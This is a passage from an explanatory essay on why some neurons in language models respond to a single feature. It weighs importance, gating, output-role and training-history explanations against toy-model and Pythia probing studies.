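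Neurons in general seem to have mixed inputs. Avrahamy and colleagues split the input and output weights of neurons in Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B into components that each correspond to a small group of tokens, and typically found several. Removing one component from the input weights selectively reduced the neuron's response to matching text. However, they sampled neurons at random, so their result doesn't show how mixed the inputs of the clearest prediction neurons are.

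### Several neurons for the same tokens

Suppression neurons are most active when the token they suppress is about to appear, which seems strange. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when such a token is plausible but not certain, and correct an overestimate of its probability.

Suppose that in certain contexts earlier layers give years a probability of 0.6, but a year follows only 40 percent of the time. A suppression neuron that lowers the probability to 0.4 raises the loss by 0.41 when a year follows and lowers it by 0.41 when one doesn't, so the average loss falls by 0.08. The neuron is useful even though years are far more likely where the neuron is active than elsewhere in the text.

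GPT2-medium has many neurons for the same group of tokens, which is a harder problem for the idea of one neuron per feature. For example, several neurons raise the scores of year tokens and several lower them. Gurnee and colleagues interpret these neurons as an ensemble, in which each neuron estimates whether a year comes next with a partly independent error, and the errors partly cancel when the outputs are added. If the errors of four neurons are fully independent, averaging their outputs with equal weight reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single neuron's.

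Lad and colleagues take the same view and point out that models are robust to losing a layer. When they deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy, unless the change affected the first layer or, in some models, the last. This is indirect support at best, because networks with a residual stream may be robust for other reasons. It also isn't independent of the first result, since Gurnee worked on both papers.

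The neurons in an ensemble can all be monosemantic, but none of them is a dedicated neuron in the strict sense. If four neurons carry the year signal equally, its direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which isn't the axis of any of them. Each neuron might instead represent a narrower feature, such as a year in a citation or a year after a month, and each of those features could still have its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found very few near-copies when they compared neurons' weights. This is consistent with narrower features, but also with an ensemble whose neurons have different errors, or whose neurons respond alike to common inputs and differ on rare ones.

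The ensemble hypothesis also weakens the argument that output neurons have to be clean because nothing can correct their errors. A layer sums the outputs of all its neurons, so one neuron can cancel another's error even in the last layer. The more neurons contribute to a token's score, the less it matters whether any one of them is clean.

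## The training history explanation: initial weights, regularisation and chance

Training starts from random weights, so a feature may have a neuron to itself just because no other feature happened to start on that neuron. If so, it would be a mistake to look for something special about the features with dedicated neurons.

### How two features end up on one neuron by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls accidental sharing "incidental polysemanticity" and argues that it can happen even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a small model with n features and m ≥ n neurons. The model's output is ReLU(WᵀWx), as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues but without biases, and each training input contains exactly one feature.

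As in that toy model, the axes of the hidden layer would normally have no special role. The researchers gave them one by adding an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the activations. A feature with the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1, while the equally long direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a sum of 2, so the penalty favours placing each feature on one neuron. The loss is

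L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

If we ignore interference and constant factors, the first term makes a weight of size w grow at the rate (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate λ. A weight therefore grows only if it is larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²). If a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on two neurons and λ is 0.06, the threshold is about 0.55, so the larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks. This continues until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

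Two features collide if their largest initial weights are on the same neuron. If these weights have the same sign, each feature interferes with the readout of the other. Both weights then shrink, the smaller one faster, and at least one of the features usually ends up on another neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the features form an antipodal pair. The two features never appear together, so sharing the neuron causes no error, and training doesn't separate them even if other neurons are unused.

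### Counting the collisions

With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). Four features and four neurons give six pairs, each with a one in four chance of colliding, or 1.5 expected collisions. All four features start on different neurons only about 9 percent of the time.

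About half of all collisions involve opposite signs, so the model should have roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. The formulas give the following numbers for 256 features.

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons | Chance that a given feature starts alone on its neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 | 37% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 78% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 94% |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.6% |

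The researchers trained models with 256 features (n) and between 256 and 4,096 neurons (m). As m increased, the number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to n²/m, and the predicted factor of ¼ was also fairly accurate. All the features in these models are equally important and frequent, so only chance can explain why some share a neuron and others don't.

Accidental sharing becomes unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds the same scale for sparse autoencoders, proving that with at least n² neurons, each of n features almost certainly starts training with its own dedicated neuron.

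Sharing a neuron does unusually little harm here because no two features ever appear together in the training data. A reader commenting on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. The researchers agreed that this matters, but replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together in practice.

The L1 penalty could also keep a pair of features on one neuron after sharing has become harmful. If the direction of one feature rotates by 0.1 radians towards an unused neuron, its overlap with the other feature changes only from −1 to −0.995, so the error hardly falls. But the sum of its absolute weights rises from 1 to about 1.095. For a small angle φ, the error falls in proportion to φ² and the penalty rises in proportion to φ, so a small enough rotation always increases the total loss. Gradient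 descent can therefore leave the features together even when separate neurons would give a lower loss.

This makes the L1 penalty central to the result, but the researchers acknowledge that L1 regularisation is not very common and is not the main reason neuron axes are special in modern networks. Lecomte and colleagues later added neural noise as a second cause of incidental polysemanticity. Noise can also make activations sparse without an explicit penalty. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* reports that neurons trained with noise develop more negative biases, in proportion to the amount of noise.

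### Equally good solutions with different numbers of clean neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied a network that has a ReLU on its neurons and doesn't need an L1 penalty. They compressed 512 features, each active on one input in 64, into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix, so the features overlapped in the input. The network then had to recover the original features using 1,024 neurons, enough for two per feature. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its summed responses to all features, tested one at a time.

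Models trained with different learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. The task and the features' importance were the same in every run, so they can't explain the difference.

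The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting all biases at about −1. No neuron was active at first, so the network couldn't learn until a small weight decay on the biases had moved them close enough to zero for some neurons to become active. They turned this decay off for the second half of training so that the final model would be at a minimum of the ordinary loss.

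With this change, models reached highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested, with comparable loss. The exact starting bias mattered little as long as it was below about −0.125, the negative of the typical size of a neuron's initial input. The change probably works because a neuron with a high threshold first activates on inputs that happen to match its weights unusually well, and training then strengthens that match. The best model trained with an L1 penalty had about as many monosemantic neurons.

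Some polysemantic neurons remained, but they don't seem to be accidental. Each model had 64 input dimensions and 65 neurons with positive biases. With 32 input dimensions there were 33 such neurons, and with 128 there were 130. Together, these neurons slightly raised the output for every feature in proportion to its apparent strength, which improved the estimates when it was unclear whether a feature was present. A neuron can therefore respond to many features because its function involves all of them.

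The researchers found similar results when they trained the network to produce a different random compression of the features. They also trained it to compute absolute values. In that task, cleaner solutions had a lower loss, which fits the gate explanation, but a negative initial bias alone didn't reliably produce them. The models also needed a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases, so training can leave neurons mixed even when mixing makes the model worse.

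### More neurons help, but they cost more

Models with more neurons had more monosemantic ones. Below 512 neurons, there weren't enough for all the features, and adding neurons also reduced the loss. Above 512, the loss hardly changed, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising.

The effect of the negative initial bias on the loss also depended on the number of neurons. It made no visible difference with 16 to 128 neurons, slightly raised the loss with 256 to 512, and slightly lowered it above 512. Jermyn and colleagues say that cleaner neurons do not increase the loss even when features outnumber neurons, but their results at 256, 384 and 512 neurons suggest a small increase.

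Each extra neuron also needs more computation. The researchers tried to reduce this by removing connections at random from the wider models, but this increased the loss so much that ordinary narrower models performed better for the same amount of computation.

Extra neurons also help only if the input contains enough information. Clean neurons became rarer as features became more frequent, and almost none were left once a typical input contained about 128 active features, twice as many as its 64 dimensions.

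### Training settings that concentrate or spread features

An L1 penalty favours putting each feature on one neuron. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, doesn't directly favour this, because the sum is 1 for both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Weight decay can still affect how many features a network represents, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

Dropout on the neurons has the opposite effect to an L1 penalty, because it favours spreading each feature over several neurons. Suppose training sets each neuron to zero 10 percent of the time and rescales the others to keep the average the same. If a feature of size 1 is on a single neuron, its reading has a variance of 0.11. If it is spread evenly over four neurons, the variance is 0.028, because losing one neuron removes only part of the signal. Spreading features this way also means that more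 of them have to share each neuron.

The optimiser can also make the axes special. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient the same way however we rotate the axes. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales the update to each weight separately, according to the recent size of its gradients. On the first step, a gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) changes one weight by a full step, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) changes all four by a full step, although both gradients have the same length. If anything, this favours spreading a feature across neurons at first. The effect over a whole training run is harder to predict, and we can't tell which features will get their own neurons just from knowing that the optimiser depends on the axes.

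### Forcing most weights to be zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a much stronger pressure in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made it harder to spread a feature over many neurons.

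The researchers designed 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These parts were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model with the same loss on code in general.

One sparse model used two neurons in its first MLP layer to close strings. One was active for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and the other was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. But only some of the circuit's components were exactly monosemantic across ordinary code. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

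Sparse weights may not explain the whole result, because only about a quarter of the models' activations could be nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped in addition to weight sparsity.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in MLP layers. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing where this changed the predictions. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked on new text whether this recovered most of its effect. By their strictest test, this worked for 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights in one of the models from Gao and colleagues. In a second sparse model it worked for 9.6 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in an ordinary model with the same architecture. However, a weight with a simple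 role can still belong to a neuron that several features share.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. If mixing were only an accident, removing it should take little extra computation. Part of the difference is an engineering problem, since current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights badly and many neurons stopped working during training. But making the weights sparser in a model of fixed size also made its predictions worse, which suggests that dense connections help ordinary models.

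### Do language models have room for accidents?

On the importance view, incidental polysemanticity explains mixing in networks that have enough neurons for their features, but language models appear to have far more features than neurons. According to the budget argument of Scherlis and colleagues, sharing can lower the loss when features outnumber neurons, so a model would mix features even if training always found the best solution. Jermyn and colleagues similarly suggest, tentatively, that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons.

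A shortage of neurons also makes it harder to explain clean neurons by luck. Suppose each feature lands on one of 4,096 neurons at random and stays there. With an average of two features per neuron, about 1,100 neurons would have exactly one feature. With an average of ten, only about two neurons would. So luck alone could produce many clean neurons only if features didn't greatly outnumber neurons, and nobody has a reliable count of the features in a language model.

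Chance may still play a part when neurons are in short supply. If several features would benefit equally from a dedicated neuron and only one is available, the initial weights may determine which feature gets it. The total amount of sharing could then depend on the number of neurons, even if chance determines which features get some of the dedicated ones.

*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes undoing accidental sharing by copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training. Ideally, each copy would then specialise in one feature. Even if this worked, it wouldn't show why the features had shared a neuron, because the extra neuron would also relieve a shortage of neurons.

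### Repeating the training run

Training the same model again from different random weights is a better test. Suppose 1,000 features are equally suited to having their own neuron, and 50 of them get one by chance. A second run would also produce about 50 dedicated neurons, but on average only 2.5 of them would represent the same features as in the first run. If importance, the need for a gate or a role in the output determined which features get their own neuron, most of the 50 should be the same in both runs.

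The features don't have to reappear on neurons with the same numbers, since the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Some neurons in GPT2-medium have close matches in independently trained copies, so chance is unlikely to explain all clean neurons. But we can't tell from recurrence alone which of the other explanations is right, because the copies share their architecture, training text and training settings.

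If a feature has a dedicated neuron in one model but not in a second, chance isn't necessarily the reason. The second model may represent the feature in a different layer, or divide it into narrower features that each have their own neuron. To isolate the effect of the initial weights, researchers could keep them fixed and change only the order of the training text. If the same features then kept their neurons, but lost them when the initial weights changed, those neurons would be dedicated largely by chance.

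## Whether neurons called clean respond to only one feature

To test any of the four explanations, researchers first have to decide which neurons are clean, and their criteria can disagree.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria for calling a unit, such as a neuron, monosemantic. The unit may be active on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play a single causal role in the model's computation, or resist being split into smaller parts. The paper argues that only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that makes a causal difference in the model, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. For example,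 a neuron could represent one variable but have no short description because nobody has a word for that variable.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how a neuron can have a single causal role without having coherent inputs. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature is followed by its own token. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. This neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs but arguably clean if judged by its causal role, because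 the model has only the variable "first or second feature" and treats both cases alike.

Neurons can respond to several features for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions or chance. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They think the usual loss for language models causes this, and that a squared error like the one in the toy models would not necessarily do so.

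### Pure at its peak and mixed below

The quickest way to judge a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most, but these can all contain the same feature even when the neuron responds to several. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a weight of 1 for one main feature and 0.2 for each of ten others. Each feature is active on 1 percent of tokens, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and no two appear together. In a million tokens, the main feature activates the neuron about 10,000 times, and about 8,000 of these activations are above 0.2, the most the other features can produce. A researcher working down from the strongest activation would therefore see about 8,000 examples of the main feature before any other. But the neuron is active on about 110,000 tokens, and only 9 percent of them contain the main feature. Among activations below 0.2, only about 2 percent come from the main feature.

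Jermyn and colleagues score neurons in their toy models by the main feature's share of the neuron's responses. This neuron scores 1/(1 + 10 × 0.2), or one third, far below the 99.9 percent they require. The score ignores how often each feature appears. If the ten minor features were five times as common, the score would still be one third, but the main feature's share of the neuron's total activation would fall from a third to 9 percent. The score also requires a complete list of features, so it can't be used on language models.

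Computing precision and recall requires only one candidate feature. Precision is the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the feature, and recall is the share of inputs with the feature that activate the neuron. Both depend on the threshold above which the neuron counts as active. With a threshold of zero, the example neuron has a precision of 9 percent and a recall of 100 percent. With a threshold of 0.2, its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 80 percent.

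A bias of −0.2 would build this threshold into the neuron and make it clean, but its top examples would not change. Top examples therefore can't show whether a neuron's gate removes the minor features or lets them through.

Automatic descriptions have the same problem when they rely on top examples. Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model compare descriptions of random neurons in Llama-3.1 8B, some based on the neurons' weights and others on their strongest activations. On inputs ranked 100 to 500 by activation, the weight-based descriptions won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons with the best activation-based ones. A simpler method, which combined top examples with the tokens closest to the neuron's input weights, nearly tied with the weight-based descriptions on the top 100 inputs but did worse on lower-ranked ones.

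### A blind comparison with autoencoder features

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this illusion when they compared neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They trained a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons, then trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on the neurons' activations. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored neurons and features without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from 11 equal intervals between zero and each unit's highest activation, not just the top, and scored 412 intervals from 162 units. He gave each interval up to 14 points, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens whose output scores the unit raised.

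The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't even form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. Strong activations fitted the interpretation better than weak ones, even for the features.

Up to 3 of the 14 points depended on token scores. This is reasonable in a one-layer model, where every neuron acts directly on the output, but would put a neuron like GPT2-medium's comma neuron at a disadvantage.

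The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude write a short description of each unit and use it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge whether a unit makes a given token more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

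A short description can accurately predict a unit's activations even if the unit has no learned role. In one control experiment, researchers shuffled the weights of a trained transformer, which destroys nearly everything it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on its activations. Descriptions of the resulting features had a higher median score for predicting activations than descriptions of the real model's features. Many of the new features responded to just one token, which makes them easy to describe and predict. Tests that included the features' effects on the output favoured the real model.

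### Features that match one neuron

Bricken and colleagues examined four autoencoder features in detail, and none of them matched a neuron. The features responded to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent for the feature's weakest activations to 98 percent for activations above 5. The neuron most similar to the Arabic feature in its activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

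The researchers chose these four features because a program can easily recognise them, so they are weak evidence of how often features match neurons. They do show that a model can represent a feature cleanly without dedicating a neuron to it.

The Arabic feature also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature is active there. Low recall may therefore mean that two units split a concept. Low precision is better evidence of mixing, so Bricken and colleagues gave it more weight.

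Neel Nanda's replication, published with the original paper, gives a better estimate of how many features match a neuron. He trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and measured how many neurons each feature's direction used. Four percent of the features could each be explained well by a single neuron, and another 4 percent by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92 percent were spread over many neurons. Even the first 4 percent may not have dedicated neurons, because the widely spread features may use the same neurons.

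All these comparisons treat autoencoder features as the cleaner unit. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes that much autoencoder work assumes each feature has a single meaning. A later paper, *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, describes the features' monosemanticity as unreliable and their separation as incomplete. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which also suggests that the gap between the two may be smaller than the scores of 0 and 12 imply, although a sparse basis is not necessarily a clean one.

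Scoring methods have also changed. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a description helps a judge correctly order new examples of low, medium and high activation. A description that covers only the highest activations is therefore less likely to succeed. The paper still treats success as evidence of monosemanticity rather than proof.

### Concentrated effects on the vocabulary

Avrahamy and colleagues use high vocabulary kurtosis as a sign that a neuron is clean. Vocabulary kurtosis is the kurtosis of a neuron's estimated effects on token scores. They tested the measure on "concept vectors", neurons that Hong and colleagues had found to promote the tokens of one concept. The median concept vector had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and than 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

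This is weaker support than it seems, because concept vectors already stand out by their effects on the vocabulary. Removing them makes the models worse at producing knowledge about the concept, which is some separate evidence that they matter, but it doesn't show that the neurons are inactive on unrelated text.

High kurtosis is also a poor way to pick out such neurons if they are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 neurons are concept vectors. With the cutoff at OLMo's 95th percentile, about 50 of them would be above it, along with about 5,000 other neurons. Some of those others may be clean too, but we can't tell which from their kurtosis.

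Kurtosis also does not depend on which tokens a neuron affects. If a neuron raises 250 tokens by a given amount, its kurtosis is the same whether all of them are years or half are years and the rest are unrelated, so someone still has to check whether the tokens are related.

### One word with two meanings

A neuron's top examples can hide other features it responds to. A neuron can also seem to respond to several features when it responds to only one. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both loans and rivers might combine two concepts or just detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, using 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

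Neuron activations were consistently more similar for pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning than for pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the first kind of pair and 0.076 for the second.

Among pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent shared a word form. This figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words, and it doesn't mean that 57 percent of polysemantic neurons are clean. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for word form in GPT-2, they reclassified only 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and 10.4 percent on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

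Ait Hou and Hwa also found that 18 to 36 percent of the autoencoder features active on these words hardly distinguished between a word's two meanings. These features aren't necessarily all word detectors, though. One of them behaved this way for 232 words and was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs. The researchers say it encodes word form, but a feature active this often could fail to distinguish the meanings of "bank" for many other reasons.

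### How the criterion affects the explanation

Selecting neurons by vocabulary kurtosis favours the output role explanation. A neuron can score highly only if its output weights act on a small group of tokens, so the selected neurons will probably look as if they exist to affect those tokens. The comma neuron could score low even if it responds only to commas.

Judging neurons by the examples that activate them most favours the gate explanation, because a gate that strengthens large activations relative to small ones makes those top examples look purer even if the neuron's weaker activations stay mixed. This weakens the evidence from SoLU models. Judging by top examples can also favour the importance explanation, because neurons that features share unequally in the absolute-value model then look dedicated to the more important feature.

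Precision and recall tests favour features that a program can label and that are common enough to measure, such as punctuation or scripts. Short descriptions favour concepts that people already have words for. Both methods can make it seem that mainly frequent features get clean neurons, and both may miss neurons that represent a property of the model's upcoming output. Counting word detectors as clean makes the gate explanation look weaker, because identifying the current token seems to need little nonlinear computation.

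A single causal role is closest to what monosemanticity means. But experiments that remove a neuron detect large effects more easily than small ones, so they are more likely to find important features and neurons that act directly on the output. They can also miss a clean neuron if other neurons perform the same function.

None of these criteria favours the training history explanation. Jermyn and colleagues' score treats all features alike, so it would count a neuron as clean even if it got its feature only by luck. The tests available for language models are more likely to miss such a neuron if its feature is rare, hard to describe or of little use to the model.

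## Whether frequent and important features get their own neurons in language models

If the importance explanation is right, the features with dedicated neurons in a language model should be among those that lower its loss the most. To test this, researchers have to find the neurons that respond to a feature and measure the feature's importance. They have made much more progress on finding the neurons than on measuring importance.

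### Probing with a limited number of neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a feature is present. A sparse probe is linear and can use at most k neurons from one layer. If a probe with k = 1 does about as well as one with a larger k, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. If accuracy rises with k, the feature may be spread over several neurons, or it may consist of narrower features. For example, a probe for "athlete" would need several neurons if the model had a separate neuron for each sport.

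The researchers probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. These included languages, parts of speech, LaTeX markup and facts about people. They scored each probe on new examples by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and kept the best layer for each feature. Averaged over all models and features, F1 was about 0.83 for probes that used one neuron and 0.90 for probes that used eight. With randomly chosen neurons, F1 was 0.57 and 0.76, respectively.

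One well-chosen neuron is therefore usually almost as informative as eight, but it may still be active mostly on other things in ordinary text, where features are much rarer than in probing datasets. Suppose a neuron is active on every occurrence of a phrase and on 1 percent of all other tokens. If one example in five in the probing dataset contains the phrase, the neuron's precision is 96 percent and its F1 is 0.98. In ordinary text, where the phrase might occur once in 100,000 tokens, only about 0.1 percent of the neuron's activations would come from the phrase.

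### Common phrases share neurons in early layers

The researchers chose 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They looked for neurons that were active on the whole phrase but not when either word appeared in another combination. Many neurons fit this pattern almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model was active on both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven".

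A model can still recognise a phrase from a combination of neurons that each respond to many things. In one example, three such neurons in the same layer all responded to "social security". Few other inputs activated all three strongly, so the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers recorded. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, so it has about 92 billion possible groups of three, although far fewer could be used without too much interference.

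The neuron axes still matter. In early layers of Pythia 1B, the 50 best neurons for detecting a phrase did better than the 50 best from a set of random directions. We would expect this if the gate favours alignment with neurons but there are too few neurons for every phrase to have its own.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran a larger test on newer models. They used 1,500 phrases that each occur at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the phrase above a random one without it. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, probes using one neuron had an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, and probes using eight had one between 0.98 and 0.99. They then looked at the text that most activated the best single neuron for each phrase, and it did not contain the phrase in any of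 the 1,500 cases.

In Gemma 4 26B, 20 percent of the phrases passed the test for having their own neuron. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Each layer has about 92,000 neurons, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. The result fits the idea that phrases share neurons because neurons are scarce, but the two models differ in other ways too. A simple first test of whether important phrases are more likely to get their own neurons would be to check whether the roughly 300 phrases that passed are more frequent, or more useful for prediction, than the rest.

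### Large weights and negative biases

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also looks for signs of superposition in the weights. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the bias by the length of the input weight vector. In roughly the first quarter of layers, the neurons tended to have both large weights and strongly negative biases.

They explain why this might indicate superposition with a small construction. Suppose n features never appear together, and a model stores them in two dimensions as evenly spaced directions of length α. A ReLU neuron reads each feature along its direction. Its output should be 1 when its feature is present and 0 when a neighbouring one is, which requires

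α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

More features in the same two dimensions need larger weights and more negative biases. Going from five features to 20 increases the length of the weights from 1.2 to 4.5 and lowers the bias from −0.45 to −19.4.

In this construction, though, only the two-dimensional input is in superposition, and each feature has its own neuron to read it. The researchers acknowledge this but suggest that the same pattern would appear when neurons are scarce. The toy models of Jermyn and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because their monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases. I take the weights as evidence that early layers read from a residual stream in superposition, while the evidence that neurons in those layers are shared comes from their activations.

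### Neurons for the language or type of a text

The researchers expected context features, such as "this text is French" or "this text is Python code", to be the best candidates for dedicated neurons. These features affect the prediction of many tokens, and they are present at the same time as many other features, which makes sharing neurons more harmful.

To find such neurons, the researchers averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and trained probes to identify the passage's language, programming language or source. Averaging can hide brief responses to other features, so they also checked the activations token by token. They found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that seemed to be active in only one context. For example, a neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B is active on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages that use the word.

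When the researchers set the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model to zero, the loss on French passages rose by an average of 8 percent, while the loss in other contexts hardly changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2 percent. The larger model probably has other ways to recognise French, so even a neuron that responds only to French may not be the only one that represents the language.

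In later work on larger models, *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) set groups of language-specific or culture-specific neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. This mainly harmed predictions for the corresponding language or culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. The result is good evidence that some neurons specialise in a language or culture, but it doesn't show that any single neuron is dedicated to one.

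These experiments may also miss rare features that share a context neuron. If removing the neuron raises the loss by 1 nat on the one token in 10,000 where such a feature occurs, the average loss on ordinary text rises by only 0.0001 nats. The researchers call the context neurons only "seemingly" monosemantic, and consider very rare features perhaps the hardest thing to rule out.

### What the explanations predict for three features

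The table compares a context, a common phrase and a rare name. It uses the stronger version of the gate explanation, in which the features that most need nonlinear computation get their own neurons.

| Explanation | "This text is French" | "Social security" | A rare person's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Its own dimension | Probably shares | Shares or is ignored |
| Gate | Its own neuron | Its own neuron | Its own neuron |
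| Output role | Its own neuron only if it acts directly on token scores | The same | The same |
| Training history | Depends on chance | Depends on chance | Depends on chance |
| Evidence from Pythia | Seemingly clean neurons in middle layers | Shared neurons in early layers | No direct test |

The importance explanation best fits the contrast between French, which has a clean neuron, and the two-word phrase, which doesn't. The phrase counts against the stronger gate explanation, because detecting two words together needs a gate. Recognising French may also need a gate, to turn many weak clues into a clear answer, so needing a gate doesn't explain the difference.

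A direct effect on the output doesn't easily explain context neurons either, since most of them are in middle layers. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) separates a German neuron's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through later layers. To find cases where later layers use the context information, it searches for three-token sequences in which the indirect effect is larger than the direct one. Sequences selected this way can't show how much of the neuron's total effect is indirect.

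If only chance mattered, contexts and phrases should be equally likely to have clean neurons. Chance could still determine which contexts get them.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* estimates that GPT-3, an older and much larger model, stores information about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million). This is the best argument that most names can't have their own neurons. A model also may not need a separate direction for every person. The researchers found neurons that respond to a person's gender, to whether the person is alive and to particular sports, so a model could represent some facts about a footballer by combining features that many people share.

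### Frequency, importance and correlation change together

French and "social security" differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that importance is the cause. French is more frequent, and representing it probably lowers the average loss more. French also appears together with thousands of words and grammatical features, while two-word phrases, like other n-grams, exclude one another. This difference alone could make French more likely to get its own neuron, even if French and the phrase were equally frequent and important.

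French prose and Go code rarely appear in the same passage, yet removing a neuron for one seems to leave predictions for the other almost unchanged. So features that rarely appear together don't always share a neuron.

Another difference is that phrases are either present or absent, while the evidence for a language may build up gradually. The researchers suggest that a model may represent "this text is French" as a matter of degree. Interference is then more harmful, because a strong response to another feature can look like weak evidence for French.

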